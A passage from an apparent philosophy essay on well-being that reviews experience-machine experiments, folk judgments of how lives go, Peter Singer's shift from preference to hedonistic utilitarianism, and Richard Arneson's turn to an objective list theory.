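| Already inside, reality is wealth in Monaco (De Brigard) | 24 students | 50% |
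| Boris, happier in the machine (Weijers) | 77 students | 55% |
| Machine (Hindriks and Douven) | | 29% |
| Pill (Hindriks and Douven) | | 53% |
| Best for yourself (Weijers) | 140 US adults online | 42% |
| Best for yourself, family and friends in machines (Weijers) | 101 US adults online | 68% |
| Boris, equally happy either way (Rowland) | 81 adults online | 10% |

### How much of the refusal is status quo bias

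Hedonists mostly explain refusals to plug into the experience machine by status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. In 2011, Weijers argued in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that this bias was the best explanation of why people choose reality. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have also used it to defend hedonism. De Brigard's *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) adds risk aversion as a second explanation and mentions people who find meaning and fulfilment in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

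De Brigard's most striking figure, that only 13% chose reality when it meant prison, is his least useful, because people can value reality a great deal and still not want to be locked up. The Monaco version is a better test. Half of the students stayed in the machine even though they would have had a fortune in reality, but with only 24 answers, the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 70%. In another version, De Brigard stressed that life outside was nothing like the life the students had known, and 59% stayed. Basil Smith put a similar story to a more varied group in two countries, and 71% stayed, so the result does not depend on one class of American students.

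Status quo bias may not be the right explanation for why people chose to stay in De Brigard's machine. Smith objected that anyone who leaves it loses every relationship she has. A student who turns down a real life in Monaco because she would miss her friends may be making a mistake, since those friends were simulated, but she does not seem to be trying to maximise her pleasure. De Brigard's results are stronger evidence that many people do not put reality first than that people care only about experience.

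Weijers's versions roughly measure how much each change matters. Moving from Nozick's case to the Boris case raised the share choosing the machine by about 40 percentage points. Weijers attributes about 16 points to removing distractions while still asking about the reader's own life, 12 to asking about a stranger, and 12 to giving the stranger a past in the machine. Only the last change concerns only the status quo, although asking about a stranger probably weakens the pull of one's present life too. The last change also made a difference of about 12 points in an earlier round of the experiment. In that round, 75 of 124 students chose the machine for a Boris who had lived both ways, and 45 of 93 chose it for one who had not. Status quo bias therefore looks real, but it explains well under half of the shift unless it also causes much of the effect of asking about a stranger.

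Some people also refuse because they do not accept the story. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, 34% of the students who rejected Nozick's machine in Weijers's test gave reasons that conflicted with the stipulations, such as a fear that it would break down. Another 10% seemed to add something to the story, for instance that the machine was scary or unnatural. This second group may not have made a mistake, because Nozick himself refused partly because the machine was artificial. But even if we discard both groups, and assume that they do not overlap, about 37 of the 66 refusals remain, against 13 students who would enter, so nearly three quarters of the remaining students refuse.

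Philosophers do not seem to be much better than lay people at keeping to the stipulations. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr tested the claim that experts are immune to these biases. He found such lapses of imagination in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the lay people who did. The philosophers' answers to different versions of the case were only slightly more consistent than the lay people's. Some participants rejected the machine for themselves but would have advised a stranger to enter it permanently. These results make it harder to give the survey's 76.9% extra weight just because philosophers have thought about the case for longer.

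### What people might be refusing to give up

Acceptance was 24 percentage points higher for Hindriks and Douven's pill than for the experience machine, which hedonists can take as a sign that people dislike tanks and electrodes more than illusions. The Internet Encyclopedia objects that the pill poses a different question, because it changes how people feel but not what they perceive. Someone who takes it keeps her real friends and work, and loses only the fit between her feelings and her circumstances. An objective list theorist could therefore take the pill without giving up anything on his list.

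Even so, almost half of the respondents turned it down. This is consistent with Nozick's 1989 claim that we want our emotions to fit the facts, and want a life and a self to which happiness is a fitting response. If respondents refused for that reason, their refusals count against hedonism, even though the offer did not require them to leave reality.

Weijers's 2018 study suggests that much of what people value in reality is the other people in it. When participants imagined that only they had been offered a machine, 58% thought they would do best to stay out. When they imagined that their family and friends had all gone into machines, this fell to 32%. Weijers concluded that reality is worth about half as much to people once they have lost their existing relationships.

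This result is awkward for anyone who thinks that bare contact with reality is a great good, but it helps hedonists less than it first appears. In both versions, the machine supplies enhanced versions of the reader's favourite people, and she will never notice the difference. If only her experiences mattered, whether the originals were still available outside should make little difference. A hedonist can answer that respondents were thinking of what they owed to the people they would leave behind, despite the instruction to ignore such obligations. A sense of duty would explain the fall just as well, because in the second version respondents would have nobody left to abandon.

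Weijers also found that, in the first version, people who had felt depressed during the past week and people interested in virtual reality were more likely to choose the machine. He had tested many variables and had not yet corrected for multiple comparisons, so either association may be spurious. If the association with depression is real, some people who choose the machine may be comparing it with an unusually unhappy life, a comparison Nozick meant to exclude.

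### How the critics of hedonism reply

Rowland's main reply to the new experiments is that people can value reality and still choose the machine. He points out that someone who thinks pleasure is the most important good, but not the only one, will prefer great pleasure in a machine to much less pleasure in reality. So she will agree with hedonists about the Boris and prison cases even though she thinks hedonism is false. De Brigard's figures fit Rowland's reply, since far more students wanted to stay in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco.

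To separate the two views, Rowland made the lives equally happy. Of his 81 respondents, 73 said that Boris should choose reality. Seven of the other eight gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The obvious defect is that Rowland offered no option for saying that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist believes. He replies that respondents had to explain their answers, and that only one of the 73 said it made no difference, while most said that reality mattered in itself. People who thought the lives equal should also have split about evenly between the two boxes.

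A subtler objection is that respondents in this version can choose reality without giving up any pleasure. Suppose a respondent is 90% confident that hedonism is true, but thinks there is a 10% chance that a real life is better by 5 units. Choosing reality then has an expected benefit of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 units, so she should tick "reality" even though she is nearly certain that it is worthless in itself. The Internet Encyclopedia calls this the freebie problem and concludes that a good test must make people give up a significant amount of pleasure.

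In Weijers's Boris case, respondents judge which life would be better for Boris himself. Weijers claims only that their answers give no strong evidence for or against hedonism, which may be too generous to hedonism. The 55% who chose the machine could be hedonists, or could hold the view that Rowland describes. The 45% who chose reality judged that a much less enjoyable life would be better for Boris. Hedonists have to explain all of the answers favouring reality as mistakes, while their opponents don't have to explain away any of the answers favouring the machine. With 77 respondents, the 95% interval for the machine's share runs from about 43% to 66%, so it is also uncertain whether a majority favours the machine.

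Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, notes that hedonists have used such results to deny any widespread intuition against their theory. They seem to be right that the thought experiment is not the decisive argument that textbooks presented. But whether people say they would enter or stay in the machine is a poor measure of what they think is good for them. When experimenters ask directly what is best for a person, a large minority still choose reality, even when it means much less pleasure.

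In the experiment closest to hedonium, conducted at a Chinese university, Kimberly Inglis (2021) described a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives a constant high like that of heroin, with no virtual world. Only 5.3% of her participants agreed that this was a good future that we should desire to achieve. This was the first such experiment in China, and the aversion to these machines is evidently not confined to English-speaking students. But Inglis asked whether the whole future was good, so participants could have said no even if they thought everyone in it would be well off. The Internet Encyclopedia adds that some may have pictured the machine as boring, although the scenario stipulates that nobody connected to it could be bored.

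### How other people judge whole lives

In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues set out to test Parfit's three theories against everyday judgments of how someone's life is going. They found no earlier experiment that had compared all three. They recruited 1,253 people online and gave each a short story about the life of a man called Richard, who was a painter, an investor or a footballer, depending on the version. Some stories varied how happy he was, some how successful he was, and some whether this was the career he had wanted, and the researchers tried to hold everything else fixed. Participants then rated how well his life had gone for him, from 1 to 7.

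| What varied | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.9 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Achievement | 5.4 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| Getting what he wanted | 5.6 | 5.6 | 6.5 |

All three made a difference. Happiness made the largest, almost entirely because sadness lowered ratings so much. Making Richard sad instead of neutral lowered his rating by 1.9 points, while failure lowered it by only 0.5 and an unwanted career did not lower it at all. Making him happy instead of neutral raised it by 0.9, about the same as success or having the career he wanted. The top ratings are close to the maximum of 7, which may hide some differences. Still, these participants seem to have thought that misery is especially bad for a person, but not that happiness is especially good.

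The achievement stories test hedonism directly. Richard, their main character, is very happy, loves painting and does not care about recognition. Participants nonetheless rated his life 1.3 points higher when he became famous than when his work remained unknown. They may have assumed that fame made him happier, although the authors tried to prevent this by repeatedly describing him as happy in every version.

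A second experiment, with 1,128 participants, described people who had either happiness or one of the other two goods, but not both. For example, some participants read about Jenny, a cheerful ballet teacher in a small town who had always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris. Others read about a Jenny who had become that ballerina and was miserable. The happy people who had not got what they wanted scored 5.6 on average, and the unhappy people who had got it scored 3.7. When happiness was contrasted with achievement, the happy and unsuccessful people scored 5.0 and the unhappy and successful people scored 3.9.

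Bronsteen and colleagues admit that nobody can say whether Jenny's misery is as extreme as her success. They therefore rely more on a statistical analysis of how participants rated each character's happiness, success and satisfaction. In the stories that set happiness against success, a rise of one standard deviation in rated happiness went with a rise of 0.57 in the well-being rating, compared with 0.41 for satisfaction and 0.20 for success. In the stories about unfulfilled wishes, happiness again had the largest effect, at 0.66.

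The stories may also favour happiness in a way this analysis does not correct for. The happy Jenny goes bowling with her friends at weekends, while the famous Jenny goes to parties where she feels pressure to impress celebrity acquaintances. Friendship is on almost every philosopher's list of what makes a life go well. Some participants who preferred the happy Jenny's life may have been responding to her friends as well as her mood.

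Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron had found a similar pattern in 2019 with a story much like Nagel's about the betrayed man. Participants' ratings of both his happiness and his well-being depended mainly on how he felt. The deception mattered more when they judged whether he was "doing well" or had a "good life" or an "enviable life" than when they judged whether he was happy. In further experiments, objective conditions had a sizeable effect on judgments of well-being, though a much smaller one than feelings did.

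In a series of studies, Jonathan Phillips, Joshua Knobe and colleagues found that people are less willing to call someone happy if they think the person is morally bad. They found this among academics too, including some who study happiness. Yang, Knobe and Dunham reported in 2021 that a person's moral character changes these judgments but their intelligence does not. So when participants rate Jenny's happiness, they may be judging more than her feelings. If they are, the link between rated happiness and rated well-being makes ordinary opinion look closer to hedonism than it is. The low ratings for people whom the stories describe as sad, angry and irritable are harder to explain this way.

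### Comparing these judgments with philosophers' theories

Bronsteen and colleagues contrast their results with the 2020 survey, in which objective list theory came first and hedonism last. They suggest that philosophers may be drawn to happiness in the same way when they consider particular lives, but overrule that intuition on reflection. Of the four authors, one accepts Nozick's experience machine argument, two reject it and one is undecided.

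The two groups may disagree less than the rankings suggest. The ratings reflect how much weight participants gave to each good, which the survey could not measure. An objective list theorist who gives happiness most of the weight would rate Richard and Jenny much as the lay participants did. Both groups may therefore reject hedonism and still value happiness highly.

There may be a real difference about desire. Participants rated Richard's life no lower when his career was unwanted than when he was indifferent to it. However, the study did not test informed-desire theory, and it covered only a few goods. Most objective list theorists do not have fame and professional success in mind, and an experiment about knowledge or friendship might have given a different ranking.

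People rarely have to choose between the theories in daily life, because the goods that the theories emphasise tend to occur together. In three online samples of 504, 303 and 406 people, Margolis and colleagues measured the five kinds of well-being they distinguish. The goods on their non-Aristotelian list were wealth, sex, beauty and status. After correction for measurement error, the correlations between the measures ranged from 0.50 to 0.79. Pleasant feeling correlated at 0.71 with fulfilled desires and at 0.62 with eudaimonia. Participants rated themselves on every measure, so these correlations may partly reflect a tendency of cheerful people to give high ratings.

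Margolis and colleagues warn against treating the measures as interchangeable. Open-mindedness, for example, correlated at 0.45 with eudaimonia but hardly at all with satisfaction about one's desires. Small divergences between the goods must also be common. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.62 between pleasure and eudaimonia means that nearly three people in ten are above average on pleasure and below average on eudaimonia, or the reverse. Under the same assumption, large divergences would be rare. Fewer than one in 500 of the people in the top tenth for pleasure would be in the bottom tenth for eudaimonia.

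Someone who has watched her friends' lives for years will therefore have seen very few that are full of pleasure and empty of everything else. She can learn a good deal about what makes people's lives go better without learning which theory explains it. To decide between the theories, she has to imagine people like Nagel's deceived man or the occupant of Nozick's tank, and she can't check her answer because she doesn't know anyone like them.

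## Peter Singer's change from preference to hedonistic utilitarianism

A philosopher's published work can show opinion changing over decades, which a survey or experiment done at one moment can't. The best-known recent case is Peter Singer, the Australian author of *Animal Liberation* (1975), a founding text of the modern animal movement. For most of his career, Singer was a preference utilitarian, who thought the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected. In a 2014 book with the Polish philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, he instead defended hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain.

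Within a few years, Singer changed his mind about both what is good for people and metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. He had thought that moral judgments are a kind of command, but came to think that some of them are objectively correct. Singer (2025), in *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, connects the two changes. If his new view of metaethics were enough to establish hedonism, other philosophers who believe in objective reasons should be moving towards hedonism too.

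### The preference view and its source in Hare

As an undergraduate in the 1960s, Singer thought that moral judgments express emotions. He then studied at Oxford with R. M. Hare, whose theory, universal prescriptivism, gave reason a larger part. On the podcast Mindscape, Singer explains how Hare got from the nature of moral judgments to preference utilitarianism. The argument goes roughly like this:

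1. A moral judgment is a prescription, something like a command.
2. It must also be universalisable, so a person who makes it has to stick to it even if she and the other people involved swap places.
3. To imagine herself properly in someone else's place, she has to take on what he wants and how much he wants it.
4. The only act she can prescribe from every place at once is therefore the one that best satisfies all those preferences together.

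Suppose four friends are choosing a restaurant. Three enjoy spicy Sichuan food and the fourth can't bear it. Anyone who imagines being each of them in turn ends up with three mild wishes for Sichuan and one strong wish against it, and has to weigh them as though all four were her own. In this argument, a wish counts whether or not it is worth having. The argument rested on a view Singer took from David Hume, that reason can tell people how to get what they want but not what to want. If no preference can be mistaken in itself, there are no grounds for leaving any out.

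Singer knew hedonistic utilitarianism well when he was a preference utilitarian. In an interview with The Sun Magazine, he called the traditional concern with pleasure and pain "a little too narrow". He added that the two kinds of utilitarianism mostly overlap in practice, since most sentient beings strongly want to enjoy their lives and avoid pain. In *Interview with Pr. Peter Singer*, Delord described Singer's goal as reducing pain and maximising pleasure, and Singer corrected him, saying it was to satisfy preferences.

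The difference mattered most for the ethics of killing. If only the total amount of pleasure counts, then painlessly killing a happy animal and creating an equally happy one in its place does no harm overall, and the same is true of people. Singer (2011) calls this the replaceability argument in *Taking Life*, an extract from the third edition of his textbook *Practical Ethics*. A preference utilitarian can accept it for animals with no thoughts about the future and still reject it for people, because a person wants to go on living and creating somebody else does not satisfy that want. According to Persson (1995), in *Peter Singer on why persons are irreplaceable*, Singer had once suggested applying a different version of utilitarianism to each kind of being. He dropped that suggestion in the second edition of *Practical Ethics* because he thought preference utilitarianism could draw the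 distinction by itself.

### The strain in the 2011 edition

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had objected that this distinction does not hold. He asked why, if other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live, new preferences that we create and satisfy can't outweigh it too. Singer answered in 2011 that satisfying an existing preference is good, but creating one in order to satisfy it is not. Nobody makes herself thirsty because there is plenty of water to drink. People do walk to work up an appetite before a good dinner, but they do it to enjoy the meal more.

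He therefore proposed what he called the debit model, in which creating a preference adds a debt to a moral ledger and satisfying it only cancels that debt. The model explains why it is wrong to have a child who will be miserable although there is no duty to have one who will be happy. But it also implies that it would have been better if nobody had been born, which Singer found very hard to accept. Someone who satisfies 990 of a thousand preferences leaves ten debts in the ledger, while someone who never exists leaves none, and everybody dies with some wishes unfulfilled.

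Singer tested the debit model on two imagined universes. One has no sentient life, and the other has several billion people who have love, friendship, meaningful work, knowledge and great art but cannot satisfy all their desires. The second seemed obviously better to him. The debit model cannot explain why, so he concluded that some things must have value whether or not anybody prefers them.

In 2011 Singer left open whether only pleasure has this value. He cited Sidgwick, who thought so, but added that one could equally hold a pluralist view on which love, friendship, knowledge and the appreciation of beauty have it too. He also raised a difficulty for hedonists, who have to say that a universe containing only contented sheep might be better than the one with people in it, if the sheep's universe had a greater surplus of pleasure.

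Singer also admitted that a determined preference utilitarian could refuse to take the step. She could say that the two universes are equally good, and that our reluctance to agree comes from an evolved instinct to reproduce and care for our young. This is a debunking argument, a reason to give a belief less weight because its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true. Singer later relied heavily on such arguments, but despite this one he kept the intuition that the universes are not equally good.

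Singer now calls his 2011 combination of preferences and impersonal value awkward. He says in his defence that he began to doubt preference utilitarianism around the time the publisher's deadline was due. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that the debit model fails for several reasons. Singer's earlier position therefore had problems whether or not one accepts hedonism.

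### Giving up Hume's view of reason

*Singer's shift?* (Camosy, 2012) quotes two statements Singer made in 2011. In *Practical Ethics*, he wrote that he was more ready to entertain, "although not yet embrace", the idea of objective ethical truths. At a conference in Oxford that May, he said he no longer held Hume's view of practical reason.

Derek Parfit strongly influenced this change. In Hear This Idea's *Peter Singer on Speciesism, Lockdown Ethics, and Controversial Ideas*, Singer singles out Parfit's example of a man with "future Tuesday indifference". The man hates pain as much as anyone, but he does not care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. On Monday he would rather face torture the next day than have a mild headache now. When Tuesday comes, he suffers as anybody would. On Hume's view there is nothing wrong with the man's preference, because it rests on no false belief and reason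 cannot criticise what he ultimately wants. Singer thought the man was clearly irrational and concluded that Hume's account of rationality was incomplete.

A follower of Hume may point to the desires that the man will have on Tuesday. Schultz, in *The Point of View of the Universe*, a review of the 2014 book of the same name, quotes the reply that this assumes a principle of prudence. If future desires give someone reasons now, whatever he currently wants, then some of his reasons don't depend on his current desires, which Hume's view rules out.

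Many people find the example persuasive, but it suggests only that a person has a reason to avoid future agony even if he doesn't care about it. Hedonists believe this, and so does anyone who counts freedom from pain as one good among several.

| Date | Singer's metaethics | What he counted as good in itself |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2011 | Hare's universal prescriptivism | Satisfied preferences |
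| 2011, *Practical Ethics* | Doubts about Hume; objective truths entertained | Satisfied preferences, and something independent of them |
| 2012, article with de Lazari-Radek | Objective reasons | Left open by the argument |
| 2014, book with de Lazari-Radek | Objective reasons | Pleasure |

### The case for hedonism, and what the metaethics adds to it

Singer writes that he came to accept hedonistic utilitarianism in discussions with de Lazari-Radek while they were working on *The Point of View of the Universe*. Their title is Sidgwick's phrase for an impartial standpoint, which, as de Lazari-Radek and Singer explain, he thought people could reach by reasoning. From the book and Singer's later interviews, one can put the case for hedonism together as follows:

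1. There are objective reasons, so the fact that someone wants a thing does not settle whether it is worth wanting.
2. The original ground for counting every preference has therefore gone.
3. Theories that define a person's good by her desires also fail for reasons of their own.
4. We know that pleasure is good and pain bad from having them.
5. We have no comparable evidence that anything else is good in itself, because bias, upbringing or evolution can explain the intuition that it is.
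6. So only pleasure is good in itself.

Much of the third step is familiar from the cases of the recovering stranger and the grass-counter. On Mindscape, Singer stresses ill-informed preferences. People often want something that turns out much worse than they imagined, and someone in a rage may want to hit whoever insulted him. Hare answered by counting only what people would want if they were fully informed and thinking calmly.

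Sidgwick had already seen that appealing to what a person would want if she were *rational* raises the question of which things there is reason to want. He thought there were reasons to regard happiness as good in itself, and that the other things people want for their own sake are not good in themselves.

Singer's change in metaethics affected his theory of well-being. Before he accepted objective reasons, he could correct preferences formed in ignorance or anger, but he could not say that a corrected preference was for something worthless. Accepting objective reasons allowed him to say this. He had also derived preference utilitarianism from Hare's account of moral language, so he lost his main argument for it when he gave up that account.

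But neither view entails the other. A philosopher can believe in objective reasons and think it an objective truth that people do well when they get what they want, or think that moral judgments are commands and command everyone to maximise pleasure. Believing in objective reasons also doesn't commit a philosopher to valuing pleasure over knowledge or friendship, and the correlations in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey suggest that Singer's move from objective reasons to hedonism is not the usual one.

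### Does the debunking argument spare pleasure?

Singer and de Lazari-Radek's best-known debunking argument is about whose good counts. Sidgwick could not choose between egoism, on which each person has most reason to pursue her own good, and universal benevolence, on which everyone's good matters equally. In their 2012 article, Singer and de Lazari-Radek argued that evolution would lead us to favour ourselves and our relatives, whether or not we had objective reasons to do so, but would not lead us to care equally about strangers. They suggested that belief in universal benevolence comes from a general capacity to reason, which evolved because it solved practical problems but also lets us grasp truths that don't help us survive, such as those of advanced mathematics. Schultz quotes their admission that the argument would fail if our ability to reason turned out to have evolved in separate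 pieces.

Crisp (2016), in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*, argues that egoism is no more open to evolutionary debunking than benevolence is, because natural selection would favour neither, but instead a concern for relatives in proportion to shared genes. Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, defends parts of common-sense morality against it, such as the intuition that we should give a large benefit to an old, infertile relative rather than a small one to a young, fertile relative. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, answer Crisp that looking after oneself usually helps one's genes to survive, while helping strangers at one's own expense usually does not. They answer Hooker that his example follows from universal benevolence, which always prefers the larger benefit. They call their own argument "persuasive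 but not decisive".

Whoever is right, the argument does not help us choose between pleasure and preferences, because preference utilitarians, as Singer was for decades, also believe in universal benevolence. To support hedonism, the argument would have to debunk beliefs about what is good for people. A hedonist might say that our ancestors did better if they cared about their friends even when those friends were of no use to them, so we would think friendship good in itself whether or not it was. On Mindscape, Singer argues more generally that we should distrust such intuitions because they come from religion, culture and evolution rather than from any process likely to track moral truth.

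Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, argues that this strategy undermines the utilitarian who uses it. The principle of universal benevolence requires us to treat everyone's good alike, but it doesn't specify what that good is. If evolution has shaped any evaluative belief, it has shaped the belief that pain is bad. Kahane quotes the philosopher Sharon Street, who points out that a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking would leave few descendants. He argues against Singer and de Lazari-Radek that if an evolutionary explanation discredits our partiality towards ourselves and our families, it also discredits our belief that suffering is bad, and that a defence of that belief may also save partiality.

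Singer and de Lazari-Radek had seen the problem in 2012 and conceded that evolution plausibly explains beliefs about well-being. They answered that if every theory of well-being is open to debunking, this shows only that no theory has the advantage of being immune, not that they are all false. Kahane replies that debunking is meant to show that we have no justification for a belief, not that the belief is false. He compares members of a cult who disagree about why their leader is great and then learn that they believe in his greatness only because somebody brainwashed them. They should stop believing that he is great rather than go back to their disagreement on equal terms.

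Kahane seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange. He adds that some views about well-being are much easier to debunk than others, which could be worse for hedonism than if all were equally easy to debunk. It is easy to see why natural selection would produce creatures that think pain is bad, but harder to see why it would produce creatures that think understanding the structure of prime numbers is good in itself. If we trusted beliefs about value more when evolution explains them poorly, we might trust the belief that knowledge is good in itself more than the belief that pleasure is.

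### Knowing the value of pleasure from having it

The hedonist's best reply is that we know pain is bad by feeling it, not through a moral intuition. Someone with a severe burn feels how bad it is without consulting her moral feelings about burns. On Mindscape, Singer says much the same about suffering in general, that once we understand what it is we can see that it is bad. If that is right, evolution explains why we can feel pain, but the feeling itself is the evidence that pain is bad.

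Critics can answer that evolution would have given us that conviction anyway, along with the urge to pull the hand away. I find it hard to say who is right, but the hedonist's argument is at least respectable.

 

Even if introspection shows that pleasure is good, it cannot show that nothing else is. Introspection only gives access to experiences, so it could not reveal value anywhere else, even if there were any. Nagel's betrayed man cannot discover by introspection what his friends say about him, so if their contempt makes his life worse, it does so in a way that he cannot feel.

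Valuable experience may also differ from pleasure. In *Practical Ethics*, Singer reports that Sidgwick first claims that the only ultimate good is a state of mind we regard as desirable, and then that this desirable consciousness is pleasure. An experientialist can accept the first claim and reject the second. Singer now brings the two claims closer together by defining "pleasure" very broadly, as any state of consciousness that someone likes for its own sake. On that definition, the experience of understanding a proof is a pleasure if the mathematician likes it for itself. This makes Singer's hedonism easier to accept, but less like the theory the word suggests. Crisp thinks that Sidgwick's own view of pleasure is not entirely clear.

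The 2014 book gives a standard for judging the claim that only pleasure is good. As Schultz quotes it, an intuition is as reliable as it can be when careful reflection makes it seem self-evident, when other careful thinkers independently agree, and when no process unconnected with truth plausibly explains it. Universal benevolence may meet this standard fairly well, but hedonism does not. The 2020 survey showed that few other philosophers agree with hedonism, and Kahane's argument makes it harder for hedonism to meet the third condition. Schultz also observes that Sidgwick's axioms refer only to "good", and that reading this as pleasure is an extra and perhaps less self-evident step.

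### From the failure of desire theory to hedonism

The book states its conclusion conditionally. Schultz quotes Singer and de Lazari-Radek as saying that "if there is no satisfactory form of desire theory", the most plausible alternative is Sidgwick's view that only desirable states of consciousness are good in themselves. The strength of this argument depends on how well it deals with the other alternatives, the obvious one being a list of goods that includes pleasure and several other things.

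According to Schultz, they dismiss objective list theories partly because hedonism can itself be seen as a list with one item. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks hedonism is less objective than its rivals, but it is a very weak objection to longer lists. If hedonism is a list, its defenders need to explain why it stops at one item, just as Hooker needs to explain why his stops at five.

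A better argument starts from a distinction in the book's chapter abstracts, which are collected in *Summary of The Point of View of the Universe*. Internalist theories, such as desire theory, hold that what is good for someone must in some way attract her or resonate with her. Externalist theories, such as perfectionism, deny this. Sidgwick's hedonism combines elements of both, because a pleasure is a state that a person finds desirable while she has it, even if she didn't want it beforehand. His hedonism can therefore explain why Ira's dutiful friendships did him no good without counting every satisfied desire as a benefit.

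This is a real advantage over a list of goods that may not appeal to the person who has them. But Parfit's hybrid theory, which requires both the good and the person's desire for it, has the same advantage. To get from the failure of desire theory to hedonism, Singer still has to show that only the enjoyment in such a combination makes a life better, and that it makes no difference whether a friendship is real. The experience machine raises the same issue, and the experiments on it support hedonists only in part.

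Simplicity probably also drew Singer to hedonism. In 2011, he regretted that his mixed view gave up one of the great advantages of a utilitarianism with a single value, which never has to explain how to trade one value against another. A longer list of values would have made that problem permanent, whereas hedonism removed it. Simplicity favours one theory over another when both explain the cases equally well, but list theorists deny that hedonism explains them at all.

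### Singer's position since 2014

Singer has kept to hedonism. In *Twenty Questions*, he was asked why so many intelligent people who have thought carefully about utilitarianism reject it. According to BioEdge's *Peter Singer interviewed about, well, everything*, he answered that some of them trust intuitions more than he does and put less trust in arguments for debunking them. He said that their disagreement lowered his confidence "to some extent" but that he remained reasonably confident.

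He has also accepted some of the theory's less welcome implications. In Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen asked about aliens who would be happier on Earth than we are and might eliminate us. Singer said that he would side with the aliens if they gave full weight to human interests and replacing us produced more happiness overall. A preference utilitarian who used the debit model could have objected that the aliens' new satisfactions could not make up for frustrating the human wish to go on living.

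Singer still uses preferences as evidence. On Mindscape, he describes asking audiences whether they would accept an hour of their worst pain in exchange for an hour of the greatest pleasure they have ever had. Most people refuse, and he infers that the worst pains are further from neutral than the greatest pleasures. In the 2025 foreword, Singer calls hedonistic utilitarianism "the most defensible form of utilitarianism" and leaves the detailed defence of his views to younger philosophers.

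### How much one change of mind can show

Philosophers have strong incentives to keep defending what they have published, so a philosopher's decision to give up a position after several decades deserves some weight. By changing his view, Singer also lost an argument he had used since the early editions of *Practical Ethics*, that people are not replaceable because they want to go on living. As he had told The Sun Magazine, though, the two theories mostly agree in practice, and his conclusions about factory farming and extreme poverty did not depend on which was true.

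The way Singer changed his mind makes the change weaker evidence for hedonism. He and de Lazari-Radek recall that they set out to make the strongest possible case for Sidgwick's views, and Singer came to accept Sidgwick's hedonism during the several years they spent building that case. The arguments may have persuaded him because they were good, or because he had spent more time improving them than improving the replies. He also distrusted common intuitions long before this, and had published an article on Sidgwick and the use of moral intuitions in 1974. A philosopher who gives intuitions more weight could therefore reflect for just as long and have no reason to follow him.

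Singer also remained a utilitarian, which limited his alternatives. On Mindscape he distinguishes utilitarians like himself from other consequentialists, who think that knowledge, freedom or justice has value of its own. Someone who gives up preference utilitarianism but still wants a single value will probably turn to pleasure, whether or not reflection in general favours it. Suppose the chance of this is 90% if long reflection tends towards hedonism and 70% if it doesn't. Singer's choice then multiplies the odds of such a tendency by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, so someone who had thought it 25% likely should now think it 30% likely. The figures are invented, but the effect will be small on any assumptions that properly account for his commitment to utilitarianism. His change is better evidence against desire theory than for hedonism, because he had good reason to keep defending desire theory.

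Parfit's example helped start Singer's change of view. Parfit accepted objective reasons long before Singer did and admired Sidgwick at least as much, yet he did not become a hedonist, and he disagreed with Singer about impartiality. Singer and de Lazari-Radek discuss his case of a shipwreck in which you can save either yourself or a stranger who would live longer. Parfit thinks you have sufficient reason to save yourself, even if doing so would be wrong. Singer and de Lazari-Radek think that the stranger's additional years give you more reason to save her, and that evolution explains away the intuition supporting Parfit's view.

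## Other changes of view, in single careers and across the profession

Singer left desire theory for hedonism. Richard Arneson, a political philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, had left it some fifteen years earlier for objective list theory. The two cases suggest that desire theory is hard to keep believing, but the two philosophers replaced it with different theories. To see whether philosophers in general are moving towards one theory, it helps to look at philosophers who weren't selected for having changed their minds, and at how often the leading theory has changed since Bentham.

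### Richard Arneson's move to an objective list

Arneson (1989) argued in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* that people who care about equality should equalise each person's opportunity for welfare. He defined welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, weighted by their importance to the person who has them. He counted only idealised preferences about the person's own advantage, which makes his account a version of informed-desire theory. This definition suited a political philosopher because neither the state nor anyone else would have to decide which lives are good.

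By the late 1990s, Arneson had come to think that a person's attitudes are neither necessary nor sufficient for something to benefit her. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026), a critical study of his theory, traces the change to three difficulties.

One problem for Arneson's old theory is that people adapt their preferences to bad circumstances. Someone who has lived in poverty or servitude may learn to want very little. Arneson had hoped that idealisation would correct this, since a person who understood her situation properly would want freedom and education. He then considered someone so permanently damaged by injustice that she still endorses her meagre ambitions when she has full information and thinks clearly. The theory implies that her life goes well if she achieves them.

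If people of the kind Arneson describes exist, their idealised preferences will reflect what happened to them, however long they think. Anyone who expects all of humanity to converge under reflection has to say that such damage is rare, or that a better kind of reflection would undo it. Arneson's case is imaginary, so it doesn't settle whether either claim is true.

Rawls's grass-counter also troubled Arneson. The 2026 study treats this as a case of false belief, which is a little odd, because the man has his ordinary facts right. Arneson drew from it a distinction between having the right to run one's own life and being right about what is good for one. He could then defend that right without treating people as infallible about their own good.

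The remaining difficulty, which Parfit illustrated with the recovering stranger, is that some desires have nothing to do with one's own good. We can't ask people which of their desires bear on their welfare, because they would already need to know what welfare is. Arneson admitted that a list theorist faces some of this problem if her list includes satisfying a person's most important desires, but then the problem affects only that item.

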